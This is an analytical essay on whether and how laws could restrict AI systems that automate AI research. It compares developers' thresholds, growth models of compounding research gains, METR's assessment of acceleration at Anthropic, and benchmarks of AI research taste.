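A company can also change its own threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a leading developer technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, it will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act as though they had crossed a threshold if a model were obviously dangerous but technically below it. He would prefer them to honour the thresholds even when crossing them seems harmless. A statute is harder to change, so it holds developers to their commitments, but it also keeps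 a badly chosen number in force for longer.

### The same three systems under each definition

Suppose a company has three systems. The first is a code assistant that completes functions for engineers, who check and edit them. The second is an agent that tunes training runs by choosing settings, running small experiments and comparing the results. A supervisor approves its plan and conclusions. The third chooses its own research questions, runs the experiments and trains a successor without asking anyone.

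All three systems could run on one model, with different software and permissions. A ban on ability would then treat them alike, because the code assistant would contain a model that could run the whole research programme. A ban on activity would distinguish between them, but an employee could turn the assistant into the research agent by changing its permissions. The table assumes instead that each system runs on a separate model that can do only the work described. For the company thresholds, it also assumes that researchers throughout the company use the system.

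Quality also matters under some definitions. A research agent that works entirely alone but produces very little might still have the first precursor trait, which refers to automating research without requiring the research to be good. The same agent would not meet thresholds based on the pace of progress.

| Definition | Code assistant | Agent that tunes training runs under supervision | Agent that runs a research programme alone |
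|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill, first precursor trait | Banned only if it "greatly" accelerates AI research | Banned if automating part of the research is enough | Banned |
| Khanna's bill, as Stan describes it | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, since a person approves each round | Banned until the agency approves it, if training a successor counts as self-improvement |
| *A Narrow Path* | Allowed for typing errors and trivial functions, doubtful beyond that | Probably banned, since choosing training settings directly improves a model | Banned |
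| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Crosses the threshold only if AI plausibly doubles overall progress | Same test, and more likely to meet it | Crosses the threshold if it works well enough to double progress; Anthropic must then have stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Probably below the High level | High if it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Critical if it is a superhuman scientist or makes progress five times as fast for several months |
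| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Crosses a threshold only if AI progress becomes substantially faster | Same test, and more likely to meet it | Crosses the automation threshold if it can replace any AI research team at similar cost |

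## Does AI research ability compound? Models and evidence

The reason for a law to single out AI research ability is the claim that its gains compound. In the simple growth model, gains compound if AI does all the research and r is above 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Economists can estimate r from the industry's past, but it is harder to find out how much research effort AI already adds. The best evidence on that comes from a single company.

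### Estimating the returns to research

If research effort grows by the same factor every year, total effort to date soon grows by about that factor each year too. So r equals the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effort. If both triple every year, r is 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use.

To measure the growth in effort, they combine the growth in researchers, chips for experiments, and chips that run AI assistants, weighting each by its share of research spending. This assumes that a sensible company spends most on whatever advances its research most. Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. If salaries make up a third of the spending, roughly their share in one estimate of training costs, effort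 grew between 2.8 and 3.2 times a year. If efficiency triples each year, r would then lie between 0.95 and 1.07. This estimate leaves out spending on AI assistants, which companies do not publish.

Estimates of efficiency growth differ much more. The table uses the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect and assumes that effort triples every year.

| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | r |
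|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, the usual estimate | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.14 |
| 10 times | The whole process, in a 2026 estimate | 2.10 |

Progress would soon become very slow at 0.37, even if AI did all the research, while at 2.1 the growth model's doublings would accelerate without limit in under two years.

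The tenfold estimate is the most recent, but effort has probably grown faster lately too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort now more than triples each year, r is lower than the value in the last row. The lowest estimate is for small training runs, so it matters most for developers under a compute cap.

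The method also requires efficiency to grow at a fairly steady rate, as it did while people did nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the method to work once AI disrupts that steady growth, which is when a legislator would most want to know r.

### When experiments wait for chips

The estimates of r combine people and compute into one measure of research effort, but AI mostly adds labour. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, the researchers would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. How much this bottleneck matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

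Economists often describe such a trade-off with the formula

Effort = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When it is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and adding more of one eventually becomes nearly useless without more of the other. The table shows how much total effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

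| Research labour grows by | Effort if elasticity is 2 | Effort if elasticity is 1 | Effort if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.25 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 times | 100 times | 2 times |

Effort can never more than double if the elasticity is 0.5, however many AI researchers a company runs, but it has no ceiling if the elasticity is 2. The columns barely differ when labour has only quadrupled, so a company could get a sizeable speed-up from AI without knowing whether it was close to a ceiling.

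Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by looking at how leading AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed. A company that shifts heavily towards chips when they get cheaper is treating the two as substitutes. Labour and compute came out as substitutes when Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute alike, but as complements when they counted compute by how many experiments it could support at the scale of the best current models, which has kept rising. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

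The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are enough to find important improvements. Barnett's catalogue of past discoveries that took little compute suggests that they often are. But there is evidence that some of the best improvements look modest at small scale, which suggests that researchers limited to small experiments would miss important ones.

A company could find out whether compute is a bottleneck by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, compute is not yet a bottleneck. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, but companies could collect them every few months and watch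 for a change.

### The feedback condition

Full automation is not necessary for compounding. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding staff and chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They follow a small rise in research effort once round the loop:

1. More effort produces better algorithms, at a rate set by r.
2. Better algorithms produce more capable models.
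3. More capable models add research effort.

Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the cause changes by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities is above 1, a 1% rise in effort leads to a further rise in effort of more than 1%, and the loop sustains itself.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from scores on many benchmarks. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from one to the other would alone have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. In other words, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort, which the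 growth model built in by assuming full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison with February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Studies at the time could not show that AI sped engineers up, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a 2026 survey for the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% the condition requires. To meet it, the engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

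Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and in a wider METR survey technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Engineers' labour is also only part of research effort. If labour and experimental compute count equally, as Cotra assumes, the figure would drop to about 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points hides any recent change. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest points probably add more than the early ones. The threshold also depends on r. If r is 2.1, as the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth implies, each point has to add only about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The paper's conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself therefore depends on r being near 1, and it takes r from data that mostly predate coding agents.

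A loop can also satisfy the condition temporarily. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary periods growth spurts. They expect them more in work whose results can be checked with little compute, such as making a model run faster, than in redesigning the network, which takes a large training run to test.

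### Gain, delay and growing difficulty

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences reaches a similar condition from a different starting point in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He models the whole research operation, including its people, and asks what becomes of one small improvement in research ability. His answer is a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

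R = χa ÷ σ

Here, a is the recursive gain, or how much the improvement could raise later research productivity. The fraction of that gain that remains after testing, approval and integration into the next model is χ, and σ is how much harder research has become because the improvement has already been made.

For example, suppose an improvement could raise later productivity by 30%, two thirds of that gain survives the development process, and research gets 10% harder. R is then 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, and the gain grows from one generation of models to the next. If only a third survived, R would be 1 and the gain would stay the same size, while with R below 1 it would die away.

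R determines whether gains grow, and the delay between an improvement and its use in a successor limits how fast they grow. A gain can multiply by at most R in each cycle, however many researchers and chips a company adds. If R is 1.2, a gain takes at least 23 months to double with a six-month cycle, and at least 11 months with a three-month cycle. Growth can therefore look like ordinary progress for a year or more after R passes 1.

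In Burtsev's basic model, extra compute speeds everything up without changing R, so a compute cap would slow progress but leave any compounding in place. Amodei's waiting period would lengthen the delay, which slows the growth of gains but does not stop it. A limit on research ability would lower the gain and could push R below 1. Comprehension audits could do the same if they reduced how much AI-made work got through. The possibility of pushing R below 1 is probably the best theoretical argument for targeting research ability. The argument is weaker if experiments are the bottleneck. Burtsev accepts that χ can fall when experimental capacity cannot keep up, and a compute cap would then lower R as well.

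Growing difficulty can also end the compounding. Burtsev sets today's capability at 0 and the limit of current methods at 1, and models difficulty as 2 ÷ (1 − x), where x is capability. For illustration only, he places human-level general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. With a surviving gain of 5, R starts at 2.5, falls to 1.25 at human level and drops below 1 past 0.6. With a gain of 12, gains would still be compounding at 0.8. Nobody knows the real values, and a new kind of algorithm could move the limit.

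Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two developers each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other through publications, shared tools and departing staff. Neither company's progress would compound alone, but together their R is 1.1. A regulator who tested each company separately would miss this. A company that keeps its work secret may slow its rivals and the industry as a whole, whatever its motive.

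### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These models need data that companies keep private. The METR team that worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 saw much of it. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews with staff. According to the extracts Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores and records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also saw internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

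METR mainly measures progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. The choice of method therefore matters about as much as statistical noise, and the lowest figure would mean hardly any acceleration.

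Much of the evidence for a faster pace depends on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but there are only three, and few outsiders can test them.

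METR is confident that training compute did not cause the speed-up, because its growth had not accelerated. 80,000 Hours explains that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. METR thinks such factors did play a large part in late 2025, so its tentative estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up applies only to the pace in October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate.

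Staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the answers were accurate and reflected total research effort, neither of which is safe to assume, a doubling between two models would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition as long as the new model scored no more than 4.5 points above the old one.

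The amount of code is a more objective check. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from standard economic models that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the average researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, but Anthropic's caution about counting lines casts doubt on this. Others at METR disagree with him.

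METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis here too. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the public version has a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the full report might not settle the matter, because researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together.

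METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster than it is. But some growth rates appear to have risen further recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in real use.

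METR did not expect this result, which counts in its favour. Its staff thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research gets harder and has depended on ever more compute. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Lower estimates

METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they would exaggerate the acceleration, and 1.4 would be well short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. More of the speed-up would remain under the second explanation, but the public evidence doesn't show which one is right.

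Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5 times is a lower bound and came before METR had counted the newest internal models, so the two estimates agree more than they seem to. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Sam McCandlish said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

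Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has a more basic doubt in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His argument concerns another company and predates METR's assessment, so both could be right. But he points to a weakness in any estimate based on a general capability index, which can rise quickly because models get better at programming puzzles and mathematics. If they did not also get better at research, higher capability would add little research effort, and the feedback loop would not close.

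METR limits its finding to "well-specified tasks" and is less sure about broader ones. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities that a computer can check than in broad ones, so the index could start rising twice as fast without AI improving as quickly at much of the work that AI research requires.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A one-off boost can cause an acceleration without any compounding. Suppose a company's index score rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year since. If coding agents made its researchers faster once, the score would keep rising by 19 points a year. If every new model adds to the boost, next year's rise will be larger. METR's main figure compares one period before October 2025 with one after it, so it is consistent with both possibilities. METR also has the impression that some growth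 rates have risen further and that AI's share of the acceleration has grown. This is weak evidence for compounding, and most of it is not public.

Tom Davidson, who helped develop the growth model, thinks the METR report clearly supports a shorter estimate of the time until AI can do all of AI research (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). But he thinks it is only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence with a fixed stock of chips.

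He finds the loop's step from capability to research labour stronger than he had thought, because a modest rise in capability recently produced a large rise in labour. The next step, from labour to total research effort, is less certain. A speed-up of about two times without an obvious compute bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views, but compute could still become a constraint a little later, since the substitution table shows that an elasticity of 0.5 permits a speed-up of almost two times before effort hits its ceiling. Some algorithms may also need ever larger training runs to be useful, which no amount of labour could supply.

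On the step from effort back to capability, some recent progress came simply because reinforcement learning made models easier to improve, which suggests that research yields more than he had believed. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI caused the acceleration still has to explain it, and the natural explanation is that research effort yields more than the old estimates implied. That raises r, which makes an explosion more likely once AI supplies the labour.

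Gains could compound even while people still direct the research. In Burtsev's model, people can review and approve everything as long as good work reaches the next model quickly. But METR's interviewees said that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. While people still choose the goals and judge the results, their time sets a limit, and gains that compound today could stop when they reach it. Anthropic's staff and chips were also growing during the period METR studied, so the acceleration does not meet Cunningham and colleagues' test, which is about what would happen if staff and chips stopped growing.

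The case for targeting AI research ability relies on two claims: that this ability speeds up AI development, and that the speed-up compounds. The finding supports the first much better than the second. The second should become easier to test soon. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's ratings of its own work and found that Claude would lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight extrapolation of a company's self-ratings is a poor forecast, but it suggests that few model generations may remain in which to take measurements.

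The test requires comparing successive models to estimate how much research effort each index point added and how much harder the next improvement had become. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that companies would have to share, including how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the company, how research spending is split among people, experiments and AI assistants, and what share of technical advances AI produced. METR saw some of these figures at Anthropic, but the public did not.

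## Which parts of AI research ability drive the loop

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much research effort each new model adds, and research consists of different kinds of work. One model might write excellent code but waste a month of chip time on a pointless experiment, while another might have good ideas but be unable to carry them out. Anyone drafting a ban on AI research ability has to decide which of these models to prohibit.

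### The parts of the work

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that people do at frontier AI companies, grouped into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI staff rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI "leads" the task, completing most of it from a general request while a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are subjective. Future AI systems might also do research in ways that don't resemble the human process.

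Communicating probably matters least for runaway progress, since AI systems may not need to write each other reports. Deciding covers two judgements: which question to work on at the start of a project, and which result deserves a much larger training run at the end. The parts to consider are therefore choosing questions, designing experiments, writing and debugging code, running and monitoring jobs, analysing results, and deciding what to scale up. The evidence on them is uneven. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks test software engineering, not generating or ranking ideas.

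### Writing code and running jobs

AI systems are furthest along in coding and in keeping experiments running. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills within whole projects. They took one research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data reaching a model that analyses tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional credit for chips.

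The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. During the runs, people stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

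The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The first agent had planned to compare three methods over at least a day and a half, but it settled on the first method after five hours because it showed some positive results. The second tried a few detection signals, which failed in small tests, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this step "highly non-scientific". Both agents had AI reviewers to criticise their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither spent half of its $3,000 budget.

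Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approach to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures. The age of the models is now a bigger limitation, because companies have since released stronger ones. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

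OpenAI's account of its own work shows a similar division of labour. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation now do 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. Fewer people come to the office hours that teams set up for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

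However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure includes both one-line corrections and major help, so it is hard to tell how much work people still did. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decide what to scale. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system as a "parallel execution layer" around human researchers.

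### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time that a research project needs, and AI makes it instant. The other 70% takes as long as before, so research becomes 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43 times, as fast. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the limit is the tenfold speed-up already described. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

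1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Once Claude wrote most of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The value of each skill therefore depends on how far AI has automated the others. Suppose choosing questions takes 10% of a project's time. A tool that halves this time speeds up the project by only 5% if people do everything else at the old speed. If AI has already made the other 90% of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.19 of its original time, and the same tool reduces that to 0.14, making the project about 36% faster. A small improvement in a model's judgement could matter much more in 2027 than in 2024, even if its benchmark score rose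 by the same amount.

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they can change it. When coding takes little effort, they can try ideas that were not worth coding before. To allow for this, suppose that research output equals coding work to the power 0.3 multiplied by all other work to the power 0.7. This is the effort formula from the discussion of compute, with an elasticity of 1 and the shares 0.3 and 0.7 as weights.

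| Coding becomes | Research speed-up if the mix is fixed | Research speed-up if extra coding can replace other work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.18 times | 1.23 times |
| 10 times as fast | 1.37 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times as fast | 1.42 times | 4.0 times |
| 1,000 times as fast | 1.43 times | 7.9 times |

In practice, the substitution would mostly mean running more experiments. If one idea in fifty works and a team can test five a week, it finds a good one about every ten weeks. With agents that test fifty a week, it finds one about every week, although nobody's judgement has improved. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher has been rising and reached a record in August 2026, though the company's supply of chips also grew.

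Chips limit this strategy. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) notes that testing a single candidate can take days of chip time, and that an agent can propose far more candidates than it has the chips to run. Progress then depends on picking the right ones. Researchers call this skill research taste, and many expect it to be the last part of the work at which people outperform AI.

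### Designing experiments and reading the results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured taste in designing experiments separately from coding. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports back, and the tested model then plans the next experiment. The eight tasks include selecting training data and aligning a model against hostile prompts. Twenty-four human experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

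A model's score is its compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result that the model reaches in 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 4.8, which Kirgis and colleagues tested, scored 0.84, so the rejected NeurIPS papers may understate how well the best models can now design experiments.

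The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models have mostly become quicker at reaching a given standard, which helps a developer who is short of chips but is less useful for finding something new.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model label 540 submissions by originality, and none contained a structural component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the result doesn't show that only people can invent. The tasks may be too short to reward invention.

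Unlike most research, the tasks also have reliable scores to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant.

Models are still weaker at analysing results. The best human experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The agents in the NeurIPS test similarly dropped ideas after tests too small to show whether they worked. Models are slowly getting better at predicting an experiment's result before running it. If the trend continues, by October 2030 they will have closed 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible forecast.

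### Choosing questions and deciding what to scale up

TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one worth solving. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for five small experiments inspired by each. Other AI agents then ran nearly all of the 415 proposals, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way most researchers would not have thought of. About 5% of the proposals opened a new direction, while 44% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups.

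*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with research published in 2026. The proposals reached only about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that researchers pursued. The models often found the right topics and methods but seldom the concrete plans. This is an imperfect measure of taste, however, because a model with better ideas than the whole field would also score badly. Kanke's study has the opposite problem, because AI models made all the judgements and there was no human comparison group.

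The models in Kanke's study were not much better at ranking their own proposals. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment the model wrote down first did about as well. Foster and colleagues had more success with a separate language model that predicted which candidates were most promising. It raised an agent's average score on a research benchmark from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 if the agent could run small pilot experiments first.

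Neither study covers decisions about training runs that cost many millions of dollars, where a developer gets few attempts and a wrong choice wastes months. Companies still seem to leave these decisions to people. Kanke cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier companies in early 2026, which found no evidence that any company relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

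### Where taste comes from

If research taste comes with general capability, removing it from a strong model would make the model worse at everything else. Jaffe and Sherburn think taste may have improved this way so far, since companies may not yet be training for it directly. On their tasks, the compute multiplier closely tracks a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has a similar result from real research sessions. In November 2025, its best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time, according to gentic.news.

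But the link with general capability isn't constant. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. Something besides general capability must have changed, perhaps the way companies train models to work as agents. The skills that make up taste also don't always go together. Opus 5.5 did best on TasteVal but proposed few of the unexpected experiments in Kanke's study. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of those experiments.

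Other researchers try to train models to have research taste. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of research ideas, drawn from benchmark leaderboards, to train small models to predict which idea would perform better. Others have trained models on how quickly papers gather citations, or on other signs of what a research community values. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) explains that a good training signal is hard to find, because popularity is not the same as merit and a leaderboard covers only questions that somebody has already asked.

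Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research could supply that signal and drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The AI reviewers in their test rejected the bad papers, but might have rejected good ones too.

Taste may also matter less when experiments need little compute. Under TasteVal's definition, a model with twice the taste gets as far as one with twice the experimental compute. Compute can't fully replace taste, though, because a larger cluster lets a team run more experiments at once but doesn't give it more rounds in which to learn from them. Companies can also improve a model's taste somewhat by letting it think for longer. In one test, longer thinking raised total cost by 53% and made Opus 5.0 about 1.38 times as efficient with chips, although the confidence interval included no gain.

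Jaffe and Sherburn also estimate how better taste would affect the feedback loop. Each extra index point now raises the value of a company's experimental compute by about 15%, which Cunningham and colleagues left out of their estimate. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, which assume that results from one chip carry over to frontier research. Even so, the human share of the work makes a large difference to whether gains compound.

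### What a ban would have to cover

A ban on every part of AI research ability would be the easiest to justify after the fact, because any part can speed up the research as a whole. But it would cover nearly every capable general model, since coding is one of the parts. Hospitals and weather forecasters would lose their programming assistants along with AI developers.

A ban that covered only the part people still do best, which today would be choosing questions and deciding what to scale up, would spare those users. It would hold back full automation, but if people kept only a tenth of the original work, research could still go ten times as fast. To keep research below twice its old speed, people would have to keep at least half of the original work, and changes in the mix of work could weaken even that limit. In its October assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving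 about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although AI was still mainly assisting people. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

The part of AI research that still depends on humans also changes. At Anthropic, review replaced coding as the bottleneck. In experimental design, AI systems went from below the best experts to above them on TasteVal within months. A statute that named one skill could be out of date before it was first enforced.

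The remaining option is to ban AI that can do every part well enough to complete open-ended research without people. This is the closest match to full automation in the growth model, and current models would probably remain legal. But the ban would have to cover everything a developer can run together. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 did about as well when it planned the experiments and another copy wrote the code as when it did both jobs itself. A developer could therefore avoid a rule about single models by dividing the research between one with good judgement and one that codes well.

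A test for the combination could use unpublished questions and expert graders, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but an expert needs days to assess each paper. A ban based on such a test would also allow AI research to accelerate greatly until humans no longer did any part of it. That may be acceptable to legislators who fear an intelligence explosion, but those who fear speed itself also need a limit that applies earlier.

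Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, and these records could help with the earlier limit. Suppose choosing questions took 10% of researchers' hours before AI, and takes the same number of hours per project now. If it now fills 40% of their hours, each project takes a quarter of its old time, and research is four times as fast. The calculation assumes that the mix of work hasn't changed and that the company keeps honest records. It also measures how a company uses its models, so it would miss a capable research system that nobody had used yet.

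## Are gains in coding and mathematics already gains in AI research?

A ban on every part of AI research ability would also cover the coding tools that other industries use. Opponents can extend this objection to mathematics, since AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics. A ban would then have to either cover ordinary programming and mathematical skill or allow most of the help that AI developers now get from AI.

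The objection assumes that better coding speeds up AI research. Google has published a case in which it did, with figures showing the size of the effect.

### A general system that sped up its own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. The user describes a problem and supplies a simple program that solves it poorly, along with an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The procedure works on any problem whose solution is a program that a computer can score, so it isn't specific to AI research.

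Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. It found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made one kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. It also sped up a version of FlashAttention, another routine in language models, by up to 32.5%, simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip, and found a scheduling rule that frees 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. These are all Google's own figures.

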